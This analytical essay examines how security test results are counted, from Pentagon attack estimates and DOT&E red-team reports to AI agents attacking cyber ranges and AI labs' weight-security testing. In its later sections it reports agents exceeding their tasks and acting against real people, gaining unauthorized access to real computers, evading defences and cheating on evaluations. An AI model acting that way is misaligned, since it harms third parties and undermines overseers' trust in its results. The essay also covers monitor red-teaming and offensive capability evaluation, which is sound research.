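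GAO published DISA's estimate that the Pentagon "may have experienced as many as 250,000 attacks" in 1995, and stated that only about 1 in 150 successful test attacks drew a response. The test results support neither number. The 267 reports are one in 142 of all the test attacks, including those that failed, so GAO seems to have divided by the wrong total. The estimate of 250,000 is 447 times the 559 attacks reported that year, not 150 times. Smith (1996), who worked at a computer security firm, noticed this second discrepancy within weeks. In a mailing-list reply, he calculated that GAO's ratio gave fewer than 84,000 attacks and wondered where the extra factor of three had come from.

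The estimate came from a different ratio. Five months before GAO's report, Ayers had told his audience that only 1 in 500 incidents was reported. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a press conference at which a Pentagon spokesman confirmed that DISA had received about 500 reports and multiplied them by 500. The ratio may date from an earlier batch of tests, since IEEE, an engineers' association, said in a notice that the 65 percent success rate was lower than the one previously reported. If so, nobody had recalculated the estimate after newer tests replaced the ratio.

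| Attacks per report | Where the ratio comes from | Estimated attacks in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | Successful test attacks divided by reports | 52,000 |
| 142 | All test attacks divided by reports | 80,000 |
| 150 | GAO's published ratio | 84,000 |
| 447 | The ratio needed to reach GAO's total | 250,000 |
| 500 | DISA's briefing | 280,000 |

If the tests were independent, sampling error with 267 reports would give the first estimate a range of about 46,000 to 59,000. The choice of ratio matters far more, since it changes the estimate more than fivefold.

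The figure of 52,000 comes from multiplying 559 incident reports by 93, but these two numbers cover different kinds of event. DISA's briefing counts as an incident any event in which somebody attacks or breaks into a system, or threatens to, so the 559 reports may include many failed attacks. The ratio of one in 93 applies only to successful attacks, and GAO gives no detection figures for the 13,300 test attacks that failed.

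The method also assumes that real attackers are as easy to notice as DISA's testers. Careful attackers might never be reported. If attackers were clumsy, and staff were ten times as likely to notice and report them as the testers, the 559 reports would represent only about 5,200 attacks.

The total also depends on what counts as an attack. GAO testified to the Senate that officials at one Air Force base estimated 3,000 to 4,000 attempts a month to access its information. Six such bases alone would account for 250,000 a year. Kevin Ziese, who led the investigation of a well-known break-in at an Air Force laboratory, called DISA's estimate bogus, saying it included mistakes by legitimate users and harmless queries that reveal a user's name.

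### How the estimate spread

GAO's summary put the estimate of yearly attacks next to a statement that "attacks are successful 65 percent of the time". The Associated Press multiplied the two and reported that hackers got into Pentagon computers more than 160,000 times a year. This assumes that strangers, many of whom were only looking around, succeeded as often as a team exploiting known flaws, but nobody had measured how often real attackers succeeded.

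Later accounts also changed the test results. The Defense Science Board's *Information Warfare*, a report by advisers to the Pentagon, gives the share of detected attacks that staff reported as under 3 percent instead of the original 27 percent. Route Fifty's *Directive will help shore up security, experts say* (1998) states that 4 percent of networks detected the attacks, but GAO's 4 percent is the share of successful attacks that were detected. The two percentages can differ widely because a single network could have missed hundreds of attacks.

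### What the rise in reported attacks shows

Reports of real attacks on the Pentagon grew from 53 in 1992 to 115, 255 and then 559 in 1995, slightly more than doubling each year. Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks on DOD networks are rising fast* (1997) says GAO officials expected 14,000 by 1999. Route Fifty's *Info attacks on Defense systems rise, DISA says* (1999) gives 5,844 for 1998 and 18,433 for 1999 up to October, which already exceeded that forecast. The Washington Post's *Defense gets e-attacked* (2000) gives more than 22,000 for all of 1999.

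Reports rose about fortyfold in four years. DISA's director attributed part of the increase to better detection. Better detection and reporting could, in principle, explain all of it. If 52,000 attacks took place in each year, a reporting rate of 1.1 percent would produce 559 reports and a rate of 43 percent would produce 22,000. Internet use was growing fast, so attacks almost certainly increased too, but the reports cannot show by how much. By 1999 the vast majority of recorded attacks were harmless or petty, which suggests that the Pentagon was catching many small events it would once have missed.

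Yearly results from DISA's tests could have separated the two causes. If the share of test attacks that staff reported had stayed near 1 percent, most of the rise would have been real. In 1998 DISA staff acknowledged that the networks would still fail the test, but that statement does not provide a new detection rate.

### The Pentagon test office's yearly reports

Congress has required DOT&E's assessments of military commands since fiscal 2003. The office also oversees operational tests, in which military users try out a new system under realistic conditions, sometimes while a red team attacks it.

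In fiscal 2004 DOT&E carried out full red-team assessments at six exercises and planned to compare each year's performance with a rolling baseline and to analyse trends. The programme later grew. DOT&E counted 16 assessments of commands and services and 21 operational tests in fiscal 2014, and its *Cybersecurity* reports more than 50 assessments and nearly 70 operational tests for fiscal 2018.

These totals cannot serve as the denominator of a success rate. DOT&E lists 54 assessment events for fiscal 2018, but only 36 were "cyber operations", with or without effects on the command's mission. Eight were "fix events" for sharing solutions, and four were vulnerability assessments done in cooperation with the defenders. DOT&E does not publish how often red teams reached their objectives, but if they had done so in 27 operations, their success rate would have been 75 percent of the 36 operations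 and only 50 percent of the 54 events.

It did report "an increasing number of instances" in which red teams had more difficulty breaking in or keeping their access. But the number of tests was growing too. If teams had such difficulty in a constant 10 percent of tests, there would be about four instances in the 37 tests of fiscal 2014 and about twelve in the roughly 120 of fiscal 2018, a tripling with no change in the defences. Reporting the share of tests in which teams had difficulty would have avoided this problem.

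DOT&E's remark that testers needed more time concerns one Army team, which took part in more than 200 events that year. The team usually met its goals for imitating the attacker, but it more often took longer to reach its objectives. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare the attacks. Without data on preparation hours, outside readers can't tell how much each cause contributed. In the same year, several red teams lost their most experienced members, and the best teams had more work than they could handle.

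Better evidence of improvement comes from a classified study of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017. According to DOT&E's one-sentence summary, defenders became better at detecting red teams but needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately. DOT&E has not released the figures, so readers can't tell whether detection rose from, say, 10 to 15 percent or from 10 to 60 percent.

A year later DOT&E sounded more pessimistic. It reported "very few instances" in which defenders rapidly detected an attack and responded effectively, based on nearly 40 assessments and more than 60 operational tests in fiscal 2019. This is consistent with the earlier study, because defenders could go from noticing 10 percent of intrusions to 30 percent and still stop hardly any in time. But the two reports emphasize different outcomes, so comparing them does not show whether protection rose or fell.

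### Stronger perimeters, weak interiors

For fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands and services it assessed, and that defenders stopped the red team before it reached its objectives in more events than before. Red teams that got past the perimeter were generally successful.

DOT&E gives no percentages, but suppose a team gets through the perimeter in 30 percent of exercises and reaches its objective in 90 percent of those. Its chance of success from outside is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. Improving the perimeter would lower that chance, but it would do nothing against an insider or an attacker patient enough to get in eventually. DOT&E considers a persistent adversary "highly likely" to get through any perimeter, given enough time.

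The overall success rate also depends on how many exercises begin with access handed over by a persistent red team. With the same invented figures, teams would succeed in 58.5 percent of exercises if half began this way. If DOT&E used this method more often from one year to the next, the success rate would rise even if no network had become weaker.

The mix of targets also changed. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E expanded its assessments to more subordinate commands, service cyber units and allies, and found that better-resourced and better-trained defenders tended to be more capable. Suppose ten headquarters improve from stopping 20 percent of attacks to stopping 40 percent, and DOT&E adds ten subordinate units that stop only 5 percent. If all twenty face the same number of attacks, the overall rate rises only from 20 to 22.5 percent, which hides most of the headquarters' improvement.

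DOT&E reports that commands "almost always" do better when it assesses them again. Following the same command over time avoids comparing different targets, so this is probably the best public evidence that the programme improves security. But by then the defenders have received recommendations based on the previous attack, and they may be facing testers they already know.

The public reports have also become less detailed. The fiscal 2018 report lists assessments by type and by command. DOT&E's account of the fiscal 2023 assessments names nine combatant commands and four services but doesn't give the number of attacks on each. The full results go into a classified report for each organization. The fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, lists nine missions against secure facilities but gives the number of facilities where testers found a way into the networks only as "several," which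 could mean three or eight.

### Totals from other agencies

In 2018 GAO reviewed Pentagon tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017 and reported that nearly all the systems tested during development had flaws that could endanger a mission. GAO relied on records of tests that DOT&E and others had overseen and did not carry out any attacks itself, so its review does not independently confirm DOT&E's findings.

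In the best-known examples from GAO's review, a two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day, and another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO selected these examples because they were striking, so they show how bad the worst cases were and can't be used to estimate a typical time. GAO also counted serious flaws, rather than successful attacks on weapons in use.

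CISA's yearly analyses summarize its risk and vulnerability assessments, which are penetration tests of about two weeks, mostly for organizations that request them. CISA counted 121 assessments in fiscal 2022 and, together with the Coast Guard, 143 in fiscal 2023. It attributed 54 percent of successful break-ins in the first year and 41 percent in the second to "valid accounts", meaning working login details, such as default passwords or former employees' accounts.

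Those percentages are shares of the testers' successes, so they leave out how often testers failed. The fall from 54 to 41 percent also does not show that accounts became safer. If stolen logins worked 54 times in both years while successes by other methods rose from 46 to 78, the share would fall to 41 percent even though organizations had become easier to break into. Organizations also volunteer for the tests, and different ones do so each year.

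The inspector general of the US health department had testers attack the networks of eight of the department's divisions in fiscal 2016 and 2017 and concluded that security controls across the eight needed improvement. With 95 percent confidence, eight out of eight would normally imply that at least 69 percent of such divisions need improvement, but almost any organization would after a thorough test. An inspector general can choose what to audit without relying on volunteers, which removes one source of bias, but the details of such tests usually stay restricted.

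British regulators likewise select the firms for CBEST, the Bank of England's programme of test attacks on important financial institutions. CBEST began in 2014 and served as a model for the European tests. Its reviews describe common weaknesses, such as badly configured or unpatched systems, poor control over passwords and privileges, and slow detection. They do not give the rate at which testers reached their objectives, so a reader cannot compare British banks with American commands, or this year's banks with last year's.

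### The weaknesses that recur

The series agree far more on which weaknesses testers find than on how often testers succeed. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* listed four kinds of weakness that assessment teams had consistently found, "as in previous years": exposed or badly managed passwords and other credentials, systems that did not follow the required settings, missing patches, and trust relationships between systems that an attacker could exploit. Four years later, it sorted weaknesses into 11 categories, of which the most common were credentials, software configuration and the host network.

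Weaknesses in credentials, settings and patches also appear in the health department's tests and in CBEST, and working logins are at the top of CISA's list. These agencies test different kinds of organization and use different testers, so the similar results are unlikely to come from one team's habits or one group of volunteers. An organization that has never been tested can reasonably look for these weaknesses first.

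How often a weakness appears in these reports depends partly on which methods testers prefer. DOT&E explains that both its red teams and real attackers like stolen credentials because using them is less likely to be detected than other hacking methods. Teams also tend to stop at the first route that works, so the reports probably underrepresent weaknesses that are rarer and harder to exploit, which matter most against an attacker who has already failed with the common ones.

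The same kinds of weakness can recur in yearly totals even when organizations repair the ones assessors find. DOT&E describes a major command that took no more than 60 days to fix every weakness its assessors had identified, and the assessors checked the repairs. New software, new staff and newly assessed units can bring the same kinds of weakness back into the next year's total.

### What an agency would have to publish

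Tests alone cannot give a yearly breach rate, but these agencies could publish much better estimates of how often an attack of a given strength succeeds. To do so, they would need to report the following fields for each exercise, or totals broken down by these fields.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Type of test, and every exercise begun, including those cut short | To know the denominator |
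| How the agency chose the organization, and whether others refused | To judge whom the result represents |
| An anonymous code for the organization, kept from year to year | To follow the same organizations over time |
| Team size, experience, private tools and hours, including preparation | To separate weaker testers from stronger defences |
| Starting access and any later help | To keep attacks from outside apart from those that began inside |
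| What the defenders knew beforehand | To separate announced tests from surprise ones |
| Each stage attempted, and whether the team completed it | To estimate each step, and to distinguish failure from not trying |
| Times of entry, detection, removal and stopping, with the reason for stopping | To treat unfinished attacks as censored results |
| Repairs and major changes since the last test | To know whether two results describe the same system |

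Agencies could publish most of this without naming a victim or explaining an attack. For example, an agency could report that testers started from outside in 36 exercises, got in 12 times and reached the objective in 10 of those. It could add that testers started inside in eight other exercises and reached the objective in seven. From these invented totals, a reader could estimate a 33 percent chance of getting in (95 percent interval about 19 to 51 percent) and an 85 percent chance of reaching the objective once inside (17 of 20, with a 95 percent interval of about 62 to 97 percent).

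Small totals might still identify an organization. If only one nuclear command took part in a year, a separate row for nuclear commands would reveal its result. The agency could combine three years of results, or publish them after the organizations had made repairs. It would also have to keep its definitions the same, or publish counts under both the old and new definitions in any year it changed them.

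Because testers and defenders both change, a clean trend would also require repeating an earlier test. The agency could have some of last year's testers repeat last year's attack at a sample of the same organizations, while the new team uses its new methods. The repeated attack would show whether defenders had improved against a known threat, and the new one would show how well they resisted current methods. DISA's narrow list of tools and known flaws would have suited the repeated test well if the agency had published the results every year.

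## Can automated attackers supply enough trials?

Showing that an attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time takes 59 exercises in a row without a successful attack, and hardly any organization can pay people for that many. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands by itself, costs far less. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 of model time to break into a simulated company network. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $9,900, and the 299 runs needed for a 1 percent limit would cost about $50,000. Failed runs may cost more, because they continue until the budget is gone. Repeated runs of one program are also not equivalent to tests by many different attackers.

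### Ten professionals on one university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professional testers and several AI agents attack the same live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a student-level account, $2,000 and up to ten hours of working time. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools, notes and instructions. They ran each of two versions of ARTEMIS once for 16 hours and scored only the first ten hours.

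Testers earned points for how hard each flaw was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. If they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, they lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them.

| Attacker | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
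| GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Weakest professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent, an older scaffold | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The professionals' average score was 61, with a standard deviation of 28. This spread is rare evidence of how much a result depends on the tester, since a client normally hires one team and never learns what another would have found. The best score was more than four times the worst, but a pass-fail record would have shown no difference between the ten professionals, because each found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed, and nobody found more than 13.

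Some of that spread is luck, because each person attacked only once. The strongest professional had also studied the network from outside before the timed period began. Time spent actively typing did not correlate with success.

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the professionals, and cost $59 an hour, compared with the study's rate of $60 for a professional. The study's abstract compares that $60 with $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but the $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh.

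The agents also made more false reports of flaws than the professionals did. Eight of the ten professionals made none, while five of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. An automated count of successes needs a separate check that each one happened.

People and agents missed different flaws. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight professionals found through a graphical interface, which it struggled to operate. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals did, because the professionals' browsers refused to load its page. When Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main weakness was in choosing where to look.

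The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore compares how well people and agents find flaws, but provides little evidence of how well either avoids being caught.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, repeatedly runs AI models against cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" divides an attack on a company into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI records the steps each run completes and whether it finishes the attack.

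Counting completed steps shows progress even among models that never finish. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when both could read and write 10 million tokens (fragments of text). But some steps are harder than others. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent), which corresponded to about 6 of the 14 hours (43 percent) that AISI estimated a human expert would need for all 32. AISI has since raised that 14-hour estimate to 20 hours.

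Models began to finish the ranges in 2026. The table shows exact 95 percent intervals for the chance that a run succeeds.

| Published | Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
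| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Even with ten runs, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives further evidence that the newer version was better, because it also finished a range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

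Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, and the goal was to control the Windows systems in the research part of the network. The five hours in the title come from a single run. The median was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

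The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not complete. Omitting a run does little harm if a technical fault ended it, but a run that used up its time without success is a censored result. Counting one such run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72 to 62 percent.

A fault in the range itself is harder to correct for. Zorz reports that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Running the test another hundred times would only have measured more precisely how easily the models could attack a network with that fault.

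The choice of target also affects how different two attackers appear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 percent of one group of network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94 percent. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. The two evaluators tested different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed definition.

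### Ranges without active defenders

The Last Ones had no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well inside the simulation.

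To see how much the defenders' response might matter, suppose GPT-6.2 Astra is equally likely to succeed in any hour of an attack. A median of 15.4 hours then means a hazard of 0.045 per hour. If defenders take a day on average to find and remove the attacker, the model succeeds first about 52 percent of the time. If they take an hour on average, that falls to about 4 percent. These figures probably overstate the model's chances, since an attacker is less likely to succeed in the first hours than later. But if runs are cheap, an attacker can also try again. With 50 independent attempts at 4 percent each, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent, unless earlier attempts alert the defenders.

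*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges, some of which include defensive software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder. The researchers ran each of six AI systems three times. The best, GPT-5.5 with Codex, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that began inside a network, and 46.3 percent when it received more specific hints. Results varied between runs. The systems triggered honeypots and left warning signs, although they sometimes altered their tools to get past the defences. If a range records these alerts, researchers can use them to estimate the chance of detection, which AISI's results so far do not establish.

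### What a hundred runs of one model show

Suppose we want the success rate p averaged over all attackers of a certain class. Score each trial 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that one trial has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of trials has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success rate:

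Var = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the trials are independent, ρ is 0 and the last bracket disappears. Otherwise, n trials provide only as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

Suppose half of the attackers in the class succeed in 80 percent of their attacks on a network and the other half succeed in 20 percent, so the average success rate p is 50 percent. Two runs by the same attacker are correlated because they share that attacker's success rate. Their correlation is the variance of the attackers' success rates divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.3²/0.25, or 0.36. A hundred runs by one attacker therefore estimate p about as precisely as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.36), or 2.7, independent trials.

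| Design | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error for the average attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 1 | 1 | 50 points |
| One model, 100 runs | 100 | 2.7 | 30 points |
| Ten models, one run each | 10 | 10 | 16 points |
| Ten models, ten runs each | 100 | 24 | 10 points |

One run each by ten different models gives a better estimate of the average attacker's success rate than 100 runs by one model. Suppose half of the models succeed 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, for an average of 50 percent. If the single model is from the stronger half, it will succeed in about 80 of its 100 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 71 to 87 percent. That estimate is good for this model but 30 points too high for the average attacker, and more runs of the same model would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

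The table assumes that the ten models are a random and independent sample. But a few companies make most of the strong models and train them on overlapping text, so the ten may share blind spots, including some that no human attacker has. In the university study, eight of ten professionals found the flaw that involved a graphical screen. If that flaw were a network's only opening, 100 failed runs by an agent that could not use the screen would give an upper limit of 3 percent on that agent's success rate.

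A published success rate should name the model's version, the scaffold, the budget and any hints, because the same model can perform differently in different setups. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 19.4 in CyAgent on the same network. In AISI's study of multi-step attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

Repetition is most useful for measuring the effect of a repair. If one agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs before a change and 30 of 100 after it, the success rate falls by 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 43. An agent can start afresh each time, whereas human testers would remember their first attack. Anthropic describes work by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that uses AI to speed up adversary emulation so that defenders can repeat an attack after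 adjusting their defences. The measured improvement applies only to attackers who would use similar methods.

### Resets and live systems

Repeated runs are comparable only if each starts with the network in the same state. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made on the same target. Unless testers restore the system between runs, a later success may depend on an earlier one. Liu and colleagues' test software resets the target between runs and looks for evidence that a reported success happened.

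That check matters because models may exploit the test instead of the target. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. If a model on a range steals a password from the scoring system, the run should not count as a break-in.

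A range is easy to reset, but it differs from the network its owner wants to protect. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and uses no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Real networks also contain forgotten machines, old accounts and leftover files, such as the list of passwords that let CISA's team into a federal agency. These differences could make the real network easier or harder to attack, so a narrow interval estimated on a range does not apply to the real network.

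Live networks avoid this problem, but testers cannot restore them to an earlier state, and their owners usually want flaws fixed at once. Testing can also damage them. During the university study, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it, while IT staff watched the network. The hourly price of a model does not include the cost of this supervision. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a more serious problem. In a small number of runs during a cyber evaluation, agents that AISI had given internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

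A staging copy, a duplicate that engineers use to try out changes, resembles the live system more closely than a general range does, and the owner can rebuild it after each run. But it usually lacks the staff who might open a phishing email or notice an intruder. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a staging version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

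### How fast results go out of date

The same progress that makes automated trials useful also makes their results go out of date. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a laboratory with a network like Zero Energy had run Sol against it 59 times that summer without a break-in, it could correctly have reported an upper limit of 5 percent on Sol's success rate. Less than five months later, a newer model from the same company would probably have broken into the same network nearly every time.

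In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Models released since February have beaten both trends. These estimates come from small, self-contained tasks, so they do not translate directly into a success rate against a defended company, but they suggest that a clean test result can lose much of its value within months.

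Attackers can improve without a new model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen's ranking of AI models by hacking ability, already has an addendum that replaces some of the original rankings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished the attack on a live network, until a cheap scaffold let other models match it.

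Progress also changes what RAND's classes of attacker can do. In 2024 RAND gave OC1, the weakest class, several days and up to $1,000. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra fits within both limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that its tests disabled the safeguards that public users face, so an amateur could not simply buy the same attack. But safeguards protect less once a capable model's weights are public. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a July 2026 joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. A network that could stop OC1 in 2024 may therefore not stop it now, even if the network hasn't changed.

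If last year's agent broke in and the owner has changed nothing, this year's can presumably break in too, but if last year's agent failed, a newer one might succeed, so the owner has to test again with a current agent. Repeating the old attack as well would show whether the network itself had improved, as it would with human testers. This requires the same model, which the owner can keep if the weights were downloaded. If the model is available only as an online service, access depends on the provider.

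## What security testing do AI labs do, and what do they publish?

AI companies use "red-teaming" for two different kinds of test. In one, testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by tricking it into helping with a weapon. In the other, they attack the company's own computers, offices and staff. Only the second kind shows much about whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

Anthropic reports internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and concludes that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Those safeguards stop customers from using the models to hack. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the models without them, so this result is not evidence of how hard the weights are to steal.

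### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary statement of how the company manages catastrophic risks. In the version in force since July 2026, the commitments on red-teaming cover jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and the methods Anthropic uses to audit its models. For jailbreaks, Anthropic sets a measurable goal that its own testers should find more than the outsiders it pays through bug bounties. The policy contains no commitment to commission penetration tests or red-team exercises against the company's own systems, and no similar goal for attacks on its network.

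The policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic presents this as industry-wide advice that it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic still has a more specific plan from October 2024 on its website. The company wrote that it would work with a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, simulate attacks by insiders and attacks through software suppliers, and test its physical security. It called these plans non-binding and did not name the testers or say how often it would test.

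In February 2026 Anthropic published an appendix on weight security that lists ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software to run on staff computers. The appendix explains what each control is for but reports no attempt to get past any of them. One control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, to make stealing several terabytes of weights slower and easier to notice. Anthropic does not give the limit, so readers can't tell how much it would slow a theft. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second and about six months at one megabit a second.

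The appendix is clearer about which attackers the controls should stop. Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections are meant to stop most attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. They do not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 is therefore a weaker claim than RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insider threats. A red team that imitated an engineer with access to the weights would test part of SL3 but nothing that Anthropic claims.

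Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without indicating which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader who relies on any one control therefore has a 60 percent chance of missing a caveat. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers. If that is right, a successful attack by an equally strong red team would provide little new information.

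### Tests with a published result

Anthropic has disclosed more about tests of the systems that monitor its AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, the independent evaluator, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking these internal systems. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The results are useful evidence about monitoring but do not show whether an outsider could access the model weights.

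The exact scope of such a test matters. Anthropic clarified three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Anyone who had read only the first version could have applied the result to untested parts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations for signs that a model had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the search found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. Models had exploited various faulty settings but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

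Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it searched. If the runs were independent, no escapes in 30 would give an upper limit of about 10 percent on the chance of escape per run, while none in 3,000 would give about 0.1 percent. Even then, the limit would apply only to models doing what the evaluation asked, which was not necessarily to escape. Anthropic has also had its models look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, which is a harder test, but it doesn't report a success rate.

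The same post describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether teams had to withstand an attack or only install the new controls.

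### What incidents reveal

Reports of real incidents sometimes include figures that are missing from accounts of tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic's own monitoring had not raised the alarm. Ideally, a red-team report would record both how quickly the company responded and who raised the alarm.

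In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers during cyber evaluations, because an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Because the models were acting on somebody else's systems, these incidents do not show how quickly Anthropic would notice a thief on its own systems.

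### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it had hired SpecterOps, an American security company, to run ongoing simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI stated more clearly than Anthropic who does the testing and what they attack, but gave no results in the announcement. It also listed regular outside audits among its security controls in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

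The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security levels for dangerous capabilities, using RAND's levels as the reference. These recommendations show which attackers the company thinks it should be able to stop, but not whether it can stop them.

### What the rules require

Governments have begun to regulate how labs protect their weights, but only some of the rules mention testing.

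| Rule | Does it call for a test? | What must the company disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Yes, though signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim | Its security measures and available outside reviews, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No | A public description of how it secures unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | No, as amended | A description similar to California's |
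| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partners (2024) | Recommends outside penetration tests | Nothing |

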